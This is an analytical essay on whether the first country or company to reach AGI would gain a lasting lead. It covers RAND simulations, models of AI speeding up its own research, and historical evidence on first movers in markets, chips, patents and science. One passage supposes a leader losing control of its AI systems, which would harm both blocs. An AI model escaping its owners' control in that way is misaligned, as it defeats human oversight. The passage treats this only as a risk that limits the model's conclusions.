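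Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but which matters more depends on the cause of the gap. The evidence for acting early is strongest when λx is positive. Strong denial then avoids a 100-fold gap in about 25 per cent of cases if the follower acts early, but in only 12 per cent if it waits until the gap is fivefold. When λx is negative, the timing of strong denial makes little difference across the early trigger points, whereas moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the share of cases in which the 100-fold gap is avoided.

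These policies also run in the opposite direction from current export controls. In the simulation, the follower restricts the leader, whereas the United States, which leads in AI, restricts China. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person might have very little power over the leader's chip supply or investment. The success rates therefore don't directly show whether American controls would preserve an American lead.

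### Assumptions that stretch the results

The equations are linear, so a feedback has the same strength however large the gap becomes. This is reasonable for small gaps but gives impossible values for large ones. If the leader starts 65 per cent ahead in technology and λx is 0.3, after 20 years the λx term alone puts it more than 10⁸⁷ times ahead. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead could instead settle at a very large but finite size. We can therefore use the sign of λx to tell whether a small lead starts to grow, but not how large it would become.

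In the main model, AI can perfectly replace human labour, so the leader can add AI workers without running short of people for the work that AI does badly. In an appendix, Sytsma weakens this assumption and finds that loops running through deployment weaken while people remain important to production. If AI and people contribute equally in that version, an increase in AI labour has half the effect on total effective labour that it has under perfect substitution. The development flywheel and the hardware loop would therefore be weaker during the early years, when a follower has the best chance of catching up. A loop in which AI directly improves AI would be less affected.

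The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want. A leader that lost control of its systems might gain nothing from being first, and could harm both blocs. The simulated advantages are therefore the gains if AGI succeeds, and a country deciding whether to race would have to weigh them against the chance of failure. It would also have to consider smaller accidents that would slow deployment, for example by making customers or regulators distrust the leader's AI.

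Other simplifications could push the results either way. The model has only two blocs, so no third country can supply the follower or join an alliance against the leader. The blocs do not trade goods with each other, although cheap AI services from the leader might make the follower richer while discouraging it from building its own AI. The model draws its parameters independently, even though some of them probably move together. For example, if rivals can easily copy the leader's models, they might also easily copy how it uses them. Gaps could then close more often, or stay open more often, than they do with independent draws.

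### Growing faster because of size

Sytsma's leader needs only a small lead if the feedback is strong enough. Tom Davidson reaches a related conclusion with a different argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he describes his conclusions as tentative. Today, output cannot easily be turned into more workers. After AGI, he argues, a country could spend its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

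Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. If two economies follow this formula and one starts twice as large as the other, the larger one's output becomes infinite by the time the smaller one's has doubled. Real growth would hit limits long before that, but the example shows why a lead in size would widen. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the larger economy would stay twice as large. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

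The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) America and its allies together already have more than half.

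This is an important difference from the RAND model, in which any positive gap grows once the feedback is strong enough. On Davidson's argument, a country six months ahead in AI but with only 30 per cent of world output could still lose ground to a trading bloc of its rivals. Its lead in AI would matter mainly because it could help the country reach more than half of world output.

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader's own companies have a financial reason to help them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. For instance, an American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed,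 much of the profit might stay in Germany too.

To outgrow the world, the leader's government would have to block many such sales, giving up income now for a larger share of world output later. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort might be made by a group that had seized power, or by a bloc such as the United States and its allies if they extended the present controls on chips. In the RAND model, the leader would be using policy to weaken the forces that close the gaps, so whether λx is positive would depend on political choices as well as on AI itself.

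In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one critic expects much less diffusion. Superintelligent AI might design products that people could not understand well enough to copy, or that would be obsolete by the time they did. A leader could also use a six-month advantage to slow its rivals through sabotage or political manoeuvring. Davidson said the critic's strongest argument was that a leader might keep its rivals from superintelligence for years. Whether it could do so depends on the size of its lead, because it has to act before its rivals can resist with equally good AI.

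The same limit applies to Davidson's most extreme case, in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose the company started with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and had nine months before others matched its AI. To pass the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. In the essay, Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI and bet against the company. In the discussion, Davidson came to see the case as more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began, but still bet against the company.

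A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim unowned resources. Davidson's main example is energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches the earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output might claim a similar share of the solar system's energy, and its rivals could not undo that later by copying its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, and if it could not, claiming them would preserve its advantage without enlarging it.

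Even an enormous economic lead does not guarantee control over a rival. In the same LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

Both of these arguments allow for very rapid growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could also arise if progress was gradual and many groups contributed to it. He supposed that AI would change the world in the same way as the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could plausibly have conquered the world. At that faster pace, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years,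 which is within the range of leads that technology companies have held.

Nobody stayed 30 years ahead during the industrial revolution, because ideas leaked even though Britain tried to keep its machinery secret. Kokotajlo thought an AI developer could do better, since it would have to keep secrets for only a few years and within one organisation instead of a whole economy. The developer also wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, and so would always know more than any single rival.

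A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument, which had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower discovers 100 ideas a year, the follower is a year behind. If AI speeds up the follower's research to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only five or six weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets. It could accumulate them if most progress came from its own research, but not if most came from published work that speeds up everyone equally. Kokotajlo therefore came to think a decisive advantage was less likely when many groups shared in the progress, though still plausible if a single company did perhaps 30 per cent of the important research.

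The correction also matters for λx, because the RAND model measures the gap in capability, not months. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability, on some measure, grows tenfold a year, the leader has about three times the follower's capability. If progress speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the leader has ten times the follower's capability. The capability gap has grown, as it would with a positive λx, but the lead is still six months. Whether the follower has lost depends on what the leader can do in six months with ten times the capability.

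## AI that speeds up AI research: the parameter with most influence

In the RAND simulations, the leader usually became overwhelmingly dominant when λx was positive and rarely did when it was negative. The main reason to think λx could be positive for AI is that AI can do AI research. A developer with better models can use them to find better algorithms and build the next models sooner, so the leader may also progress faster.

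The leader gains ground this way only while the follower's research is slower. Suppose ordinary research doubles the efficiency of AI software every six months and the leader is six months ahead, so its software is twice as efficient. The leader then automates its research and moves four times as fast. The follower does the same six months later. In those six months the leader's software doubles four times and the follower's once, so the gap grows from 2-fold to 16-fold. After that both move at the same speed and the gap stays at 16-fold. If the follower never automated, the gap would keep widening by six doublings a year. If the follower stole the leader's software, the gap would disappear at once.

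### How RAND arrived at 0.5

Sytsma lets λx go as high as 0.5, and derives this limit from a scenario in which only the leader automates its research. The starting point is an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result about every six months. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.4 points a year. Full automation might make this progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma uses a speed-up (m) of 4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the broad quality of a bloc's technology (s), and that a quarter of the speed-up persists as a gap after the follower has copied what it can (θ):

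λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4 = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The value of s has some support from a 2020 study that attributed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of frontier AI progress to algorithms. Nothing comparable supports θ. The closest figure may be ChinaTalk's estimate that China's lag would be about twice as long without the leader's help, which implies that about half of the lead remains after copying. But that estimate concerns models whose outputs anyone can buy, and a leader could keep its automated researchers to itself.

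Because θ is what remains after copying, the formula cannot give a negative λx. To find when a gap starts to widen, we can compare λx with the rate of ordinary catching up, for which Sytsma's central estimate is 0.15 a year. The table also includes cases where the follower automates, for which we replace m − 1 with the difference between the two speed-ups.

| Leader's research speed | Follower's research speed | Yearly gain if a quarter persists | Share that must persist for the gap to widen |
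|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Unchanged | 0.88 | 4% |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 0.53 | 7% |
| 2 times | Unchanged | 0.18 | 21% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 0.35 | 11% |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.18 | 21% |
| 4 times | 4 times | 0 | Never widens |

If only the leader automates, the follower would have to copy about 93 per cent of the gain to keep up. This is a strong argument that λx could be positive for a while, but a much weaker one that it would stay positive over the 20 years of the simulations, because a follower that is now several months behind would probably automate its own research within a year or two. The follower's research could still be slower if it had fewer chips to run AI researchers on.

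The formula also has a problem with units. It gives a fixed yearly gain of 0.53 log points, whatever the size of the existing gap. λx is a rate that multiplies the gap, so the two agree only when the gap equals 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. With a fixed yearly gain of 0.53 and a closing rate of 0.15, the leader would be about 28 times ahead after 20 years and would never get much beyond 33 times. With a λx of 0.5, a leader that started only 10 per cent ahead would be 28 times ahead after seven years, and the gap would keep widening faster. A runaway lead therefore requires the leader's advantage in research speed to keep growing as its lead grows.

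### The same months, a larger gap

A constant lead in months becomes a larger capability gap when progress speeds up. If the pace doubles over two years, the gap also doubles, which would look like a λx of about 0.35. If the pace is steady, λx is zero.

The recent record looks more like the second case. Epoch's index of AI capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Together, these figures imply a gap of about 8 points. As long as neither figure changes, λx is effectively zero. But that value is the net result of research, copying and unequal access to chips, and it would change if capabilities started rising faster.

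Gan's model of racing laboratories shows how large the effect could be. On its 18-month takeoff path, a laboratory takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only about three to cover the second. The positions below are calculated from Gan's equations for a follower that takes the same path but starts later.

| Follower's lag | Follower's position when the leader finishes |
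|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% |
| 3 months | 49% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 12 months | 10% |

A follower three months behind trails by only 6 percentage points on this scale when the leader is six months into the takeoff. The gap grows to 20 points at month 15 and 51 at month 18, when the leader finishes. The follower finishes three months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop it.

Gan chose the shape of this path rather than estimating it from data. Gan assumes that, for the same computing power, research is ten times as fast with the AI at the end as with the AI at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. If we remove the tenfold assumption but keep the 18 months, a follower three months behind has covered 75 per cent of the path when the leader finishes. Most of the extra gap therefore comes from the assumption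 that AI speeds up research. A follower at 49 per cent on this scale may have much more or much less than half of the leader's military or economic power.

### What it takes for a lead to feed itself

Two effects pull against each other as AI improves. Better AI adds to research effort, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the first effect wins. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no staff or computing power. It requires that

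return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same percentage rate. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which rises about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. Those 4.5 points double research effort only if each point raises it by about 15 per cent.

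Cunningham and colleagues study a single developer, but we can apply their condition to a race. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips and share nothing, but the leader's software is twice as efficient. The leader then needs twice the follower's research effort to improve at the same percentage rate. If each index point adds 15 per cent, the leader's better AI provides that effort and the gap holds steady. If each point adds only 9 per cent, the leader has about one and a half times the follower's effort, so the follower improves faster and closes the gap without copying anything.

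This gives a second way to estimate λx. If efficiency triples each year and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, a return of 9 per cent a point implies a λx of about −0.5 before any copying. If progress responds less strongly to effort, λx is closer to zero but still negative. To overcome an additional closing rate of 0.15 a year, the return would need to be between 17 and 18 per cent. A λx of 0.5 would require a return of about 22 per cent with no copying. These figures describe the efficiency of AI software, whereas RAND's λx describes the productivity of a whole economy, so they are better evidence about the sign of λx than about its size.

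Full automation simplifies the condition. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. Progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of exactly 1, so full automation alone would not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

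Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this case in more detail, adding the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. A nearby limit would help the follower, because a leader that had reached it could make no further software progress while the follower caught up. This paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement that an explosion is plausible is not independent confirmation.

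### How strong the feedback is now

To estimate the current return, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineering was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

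The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the report on a different model, Mythos Preview. The return depends heavily on how we read the evidence, as the following calculations show.

| Reading of the evidence | Return per index point |
|---|---|
| All research effort rose fourfold over 16 points | 9% |
| Only labour became four times as productive, and labour is a third of research effort | 3% |
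| Research effort rose 1.4- to 2-fold, the gain that technical workers reported to METR | 2–4% |
| Research effort rose fourfold, all of it in the last 8 points | 17% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, since research also needs computing power for experiments, and an earlier study found that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The last row shows that if AI was of little use to researchers until recently and then improved quickly, the return could already be above 15 per cent even though the average over the whole period is only 9. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

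The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the threshold is 18 per cent when algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and 7 per cent when they improve 10-fold, so a return of 9 per cent would be enough in the second case. The threshold would also be lower if better models brought in money for more chips, which the 15 per cent figure does not account for.

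Most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code, and eight times as much code is unlikely to mean eight times as much progress, especially when the code takes almost no effort to write.

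Anthropic also compared Claude with its human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. This bears more directly on λx, because choosing good experiments may be harder to automate than writing code. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That growth suggests OpenAI finds AI coding useful, but it doesn't show how much research the company gets in return. No outsider has confirmed any of these results.

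If automated research were already speeding up AI development, capability should be rising faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that the clearest signal would be an upward curve in benchmark results. He finds a jump on tasks that AI agents do on their own, but it is a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

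Forecasters have also considered whether progress will speed up as much as Sytsma assumes. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records 8 per cent, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. This is harder to reach than a tripling in the pace of software progress alone, because effective computing power also includes the growth in chips. The forecasts also predate most of the evidence above, and that evidence might have raised them.

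### The dispute over computing power

Eth and Davidson's case for a software explosion depends on AI researchers making rapid progress with the chips they already have. The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many good ideas but no more computing power, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its models used only 10 per cent.

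Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental computing power from how laboratories responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but their results were inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. If they do, a fixed stock of chips would allow fewer and fewer useful experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing power, or more cheaply by asking research managers how much progress they would expect from each.

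A second bottleneck would remain even if ideas needed no testing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements may help only when a developer also trains with more computing power. In the most extreme version Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms do nothing until the chips to exploit them arrive. They also suggest, more optimistically, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they knew larger models were coming, and might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

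These bottlenecks reduce the speed-up that anyone gets from automation, which makes a large positive λx, and therefore a runaway lead, less likely. But if computing power sets the pace of automated research, the side with more chips keeps a faster pace even after the other side has automated. A bottleneck in computing power could therefore help the United States, which has more advanced chips than China, to stay ahead.

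AI may also speed up only some parts of research, producing a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total required would only halve. At the current rate of progress, the same reduction takes seven or eight months, which is about China's average lag behind the United States. A leader that automated first could therefore roughly double its lead, but the follower would get the same one-off gain when it automated too.

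Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress is likely to accelerate first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. The efficiency of AI software could then increase faster and faster while AI's usefulness in messier work grew much more slowly. In that case, Sytsma's assumption that half of software progress carries over into the quality of a bloc's technology would be too high. If only a tenth carried over, and the leader alone had a fourfold speed-up, the gap would widen only if more than a third of the gain survived copying.

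## What being first was worth in markets, patent races and science

Nobody has built AGI yet, so we can't observe what its first owner gains. Economists have studied older contests in which we know who came first and what happened afterwards, including markets for consumer goods and memory chips, patent races, and races to publish scientific discoveries. The largest estimates of first-mover advantage come from some of the weakest data.

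### Why being first can help or hurt

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the early research and set out how a pioneer could benefit. It may keep a technological lead through patents, secrecy or lower costs from experience. It can claim scarce assets, such as the best sites, suppliers or distribution channels, before anyone else wants them. It can also keep customers because of switching costs (the money, time and risk of changing supplier) or because people trust the product they already know.

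Followers have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to develop and wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give them a way into the market. The pioneer may also respond slowly, which isn't always a mistake, since a company can sometimes earn more by letting its market share shrink than by paying to defend it.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

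The early estimates favoured pioneers. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Among 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent, early followers 17 per cent and late entrants 12 per cent. Urban and colleagues (1986) used another database and estimated that the second brand in a market would get 71 per cent of the pioneer's share.

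Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that both databases covered only businesses that had survived. This survivor bias makes the average result of being first look better than it was, because pioneers that went under are left out. The databases also relied on companies to say whether they were pioneers. In PIMS, 52 per cent said they were, sometimes including several competitors in the same market.

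To avoid these problems, Golder and Tellis searched old periodicals and books for the first company to sell each of 50 kinds of product, preferring accounts written at the time. They could work out what became of the pioneer for 36 of the products. Seventeen of those pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand.

| | Businesses in PIMS | All 36 pioneers | The 19 survivors |
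|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | None |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 19% |
| Still the market leader | Almost half | 11% | 21% |

Counting the failures lowers the average share from 19 to 10 per cent, which accounts for about half of the difference from PIMS. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to people often remembering a successful follower as the pioneer. About 30 manufacturers were already making copiers when Xerox, which is famous for them, entered the market in 1959. Urban and colleagues listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

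Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow. On average, these companies had entered 13 years after the pioneer and held 28 per cent of the market, and 53 per cent of them still led it. This is poor evidence that entering later helps, because Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success. A fair comparison would include the followers that entered at the same time and failed.

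The study covered about 500 brands, or roughly ten per product. If the order of entry made no difference, each of ten brands would have a 10 per cent chance of leading the market and an average share of no more than 10 per cent. The pioneers' results were almost exactly that, which suggests that being first was neither a lasting advantage nor a handicap. This benchmark is rough because the study probably missed many small entrants. If there were 20 brands per product, the pioneers did about twice as well as chance. The sample is also small. Four of the 36 pioneers still led, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 25 per cent.

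These results describe market shares in 1990, in some cases more than a century after the first sale. An investor may care more about the first few years. Among the products introduced after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years, often while sales were still small.

### Market share and profit

Winning a large market share can cost more than the share is worth. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes two relevant studies. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found that researchers were much more likely to report a pioneer advantage if they measured success by market share. After excluding those tests and others whose designs they questioned, VanderWerf and Mahon found no evidence of an advantage. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that, on average, being first reduced long-term profits.

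Pioneers may also be better companies than followers. A company with better engineers might enter a market early and would have done well even if it had entered late. In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), Montgomery and Lieberman asked researchers to separate the effect of a company's ability from the effect of entering early. But it is easy to adjust for too much. When Robinson and Fornell adjusted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the pioneers' advantage disappeared. This could mean that pioneers did well only because they were better companies, or that entering first helped them develop a better product and keep competitors out. In the second case, the adjustment removed part of the effect of entering first.

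To measure first-mover advantage as we defined it, we would ideally compare what a pioneer earned with what the same company would have earned as a follower. Nobody can observe both, and Lieberman now doubts that researchers can ever settle whether first movers have an advantage in markets in general. He thinks first movers do badly on balance, though being first helps in some circumstances.

First-mover advantage depends partly on the pace of technological change. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited most from newer technology. Pioneers did better where customers valued variety and worse where customers valued quality. In mobile telephones, European companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when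 the third generation arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 categories of everyday consumer goods and finds that a pioneer's market share advantage was larger when the second brand took longer to appear. The advantage shrank over time, and the second brand had caught up after more than two decades in the market. The data include only surviving brands, so the findings don't cover pioneers that failed.

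### How quickly imitators arrive

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the pioneers of 46 major innovations had the market to themselves, from the first sale of the new product to the arrival of competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets.

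The invented example at the start counted gains over 20 years. A follower that arrives after 33 years therefore gets nothing, and W is 1. If it arrives after 3.4 years, it gets nearly as much as the leader, and W is 0.17. Real competitors usually need more time after entering to match the pioneer's product, so 0.17 is probably too low for a typical innovation of the 1970s. But even if that took several more years, most of the fall in W from 1 to 0.17 would remain.

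Information spreads faster than products. In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that competitors generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that details of how the product or process worked leaked within about a year.

It takes time to go from knowing how something works to being able to use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to appear in other organisations' work. The most common delay between companies averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Companies may therefore have known about a rival's technology for several years before they built on it. A follower in AI can shorten this delay by hiring the leader's researchers, training on the outputs of the leader's models or stealing a finished model, because this gives it the capability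 as well as the information.

### Learning by making memory chips

Experience can also protect a leader. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They found that the cost of a chip fell by an average of 20 per cent each time a company doubled the total number it had made. Companies also learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each of their own, and they learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

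Suppose a leader has made 8 million chips and its only competitor has made 2 million. If neither learned from the other, the follower's chips would cost 56 per cent more to make. At the measured rate of spillover, the follower has the equivalent of 4.7 million chips of experience and the leader 8.7 million, so the follower's costs are only 22 per cent higher. If other companies have also made 30 million chips, both firms learn from them and the difference shrinks to 8 per cent. A leader's own experience is therefore worth less in a crowded industry.

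With this kind of learning alone, a leader that has always made twice as many chips as its only competitor has a constant cost advantage. The follower's costs are 25 per cent higher without spillovers and 11 per cent higher with them. The RAND model assumes a stronger effect, in which a leader that runs twice as much AI as the follower extends its technological lead every year until diffusion offsets the gains. With the parameters used earlier (β = 0.16, λx = −0.14), the leader's technology would eventually be 2.2 times as good as the follower's. Although the chip result concerns production costs and the RAND result concerns the productivity of a whole economy, the chip industry provides no evidence of learning strong enough to produce a runaway lead.

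Companies can also learn together. In 1987, 14 leading American chipmakers formed a joint venture, Sematech (Irwin and Klenow, *Sematech*, 1996). Each had something to learn from the others because most production knowledge stayed inside the company that gained it. Followers in an AI race could close a gap by sharing what they know, if they trusted one another enough to do so.

### When the law or a journal decides who was first

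In a patent race, the law creates the winner's advantage by giving one inventor the right to exclude everyone else. Many theoretical models therefore assume that the loser gets nothing. But even a successful patent holder may have to share its income. In Golder and Tellis's account, the Bell telephone company came to dominate its market only after it settled a patent dispute with Western Union and agreed to pay 20 per cent of its revenue for 17 years.

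Researchers have found few real patent races to study, because losers often leave no record. Thompson and Kuhn (2020) identified some by looking for patent applications that examiners had rejected for lack of novelty. The winners of these races later produced more inventions, and those inventions were more likely to build on the original patent. This suggests that an early win can lead to further progress, though it doesn't show how much money the winners gained.

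*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides a cleaner test in science. It studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They must upload their results to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish them. The database keeps each result hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload the same structure before either result is released, neither can have copied the other's upload, and the team whose result is released first wins.

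Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. Their design avoids several problems in the studies of markets. The database contains the losers' results even if no journal published them, so there is little survivor bias. The dates show who was first. Because both teams had solved the structure, the loser would probably have got the credit if its rival had been slower.

Winners were more likely than losers to come from one of the world's top 50 universities (28 per cent compared with 22 per cent), so the order of finishing was not completely random. Adjusting for differences of this kind reduced the estimated loss of citations (references in other papers) from about 25 per cent to 21 per cent.

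Teams that came second lost much less than a winner-takes-all model would predict. The winning team's paper had an 88 per cent chance of being published, and the losing team's chance was only 2.6 percentage points lower. The losing paper was about 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. About three-quarters of the citation gap came from publication in less prestigious journals, so it depended largely on editors' decisions. Some journals have since promised to consider papers from teams recently beaten by a rival, which should reduce the advantage of being first.

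The teams' reputations affected how they divided the citations. A well-known team received 65 per cent when it beat a lesser-known team and 54 per cent when it lost to one. The lesser-known team received 46 per cent when it won and 35 per cent when it lost. If the total number of citations is similar either way, W is 0.17 for the well-known team and 0.24 for the lesser-known one. An estimate that compared winners with losers without accounting for reputation would have mixed the value of finishing first with that of already being well known.

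Teams that learned soon after uploading that they had been beaten lost more than teams that learned it when they were about to publish. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had not uploaded anything when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after uploading, but they recovered part of the lost credit by using the winner's findings and adding more analysis of their own.

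In the five years after losing a single race, scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work, and those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer. A measure that covers only the contested paper therefore misses part of the advantage of being first.

The scientists expected losing to be much worse than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them how many citations they would get if a competitor published first and received 100. The average answer was 41, but the database implies 79. The scientists also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent in the full data and 8 per cent in the races most like the one in the question. Only 9 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about losing may have been more willing to answer. If the replies are typical, scientists race as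 if W were 0.59 when it is closer to 0.21.

| Contest | First | Second | Implied W | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, Robinson and Fornell | 29% of the market | 17% | 0.41 | Survivors only, and pioneers identified themselves |
| Consumer brands, Urban and colleagues | 100 | 71 | 0.29 | Survivors only |
| Protein structures, Hill and Stein | 56% of citations | 44% | 0.21 | Citations are not income |
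| Protein structures, as scientists expected | 100 citations | 41 | 0.59 | Low response to the survey |

These values treat market share or citations as the whole payoff. Hill and Stein's estimate is the most reliable, but it comes from a field where the second team confirms the first team's answer and the first team can hardly exclude it. A company with an essential patent, or a laboratory that can stop others from using its discovery, could have a much larger advantage.

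### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI is the obvious pioneer among today's AI companies. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that the service had 100 million monthly users two months later. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released Claude in March 2023. This four-month gap is much shorter than the 3.4 years Agarwal and Gort found for innovations of the 1970s and 1980s, and it fits their explanation that skills now move more easily between companies.

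OpenAI had a large early lead in revenue, with annualised revenue of about $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic put its own at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had apparently overtaken OpenAI. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Six weeks later, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, so OpenAI may since have regained the lead.

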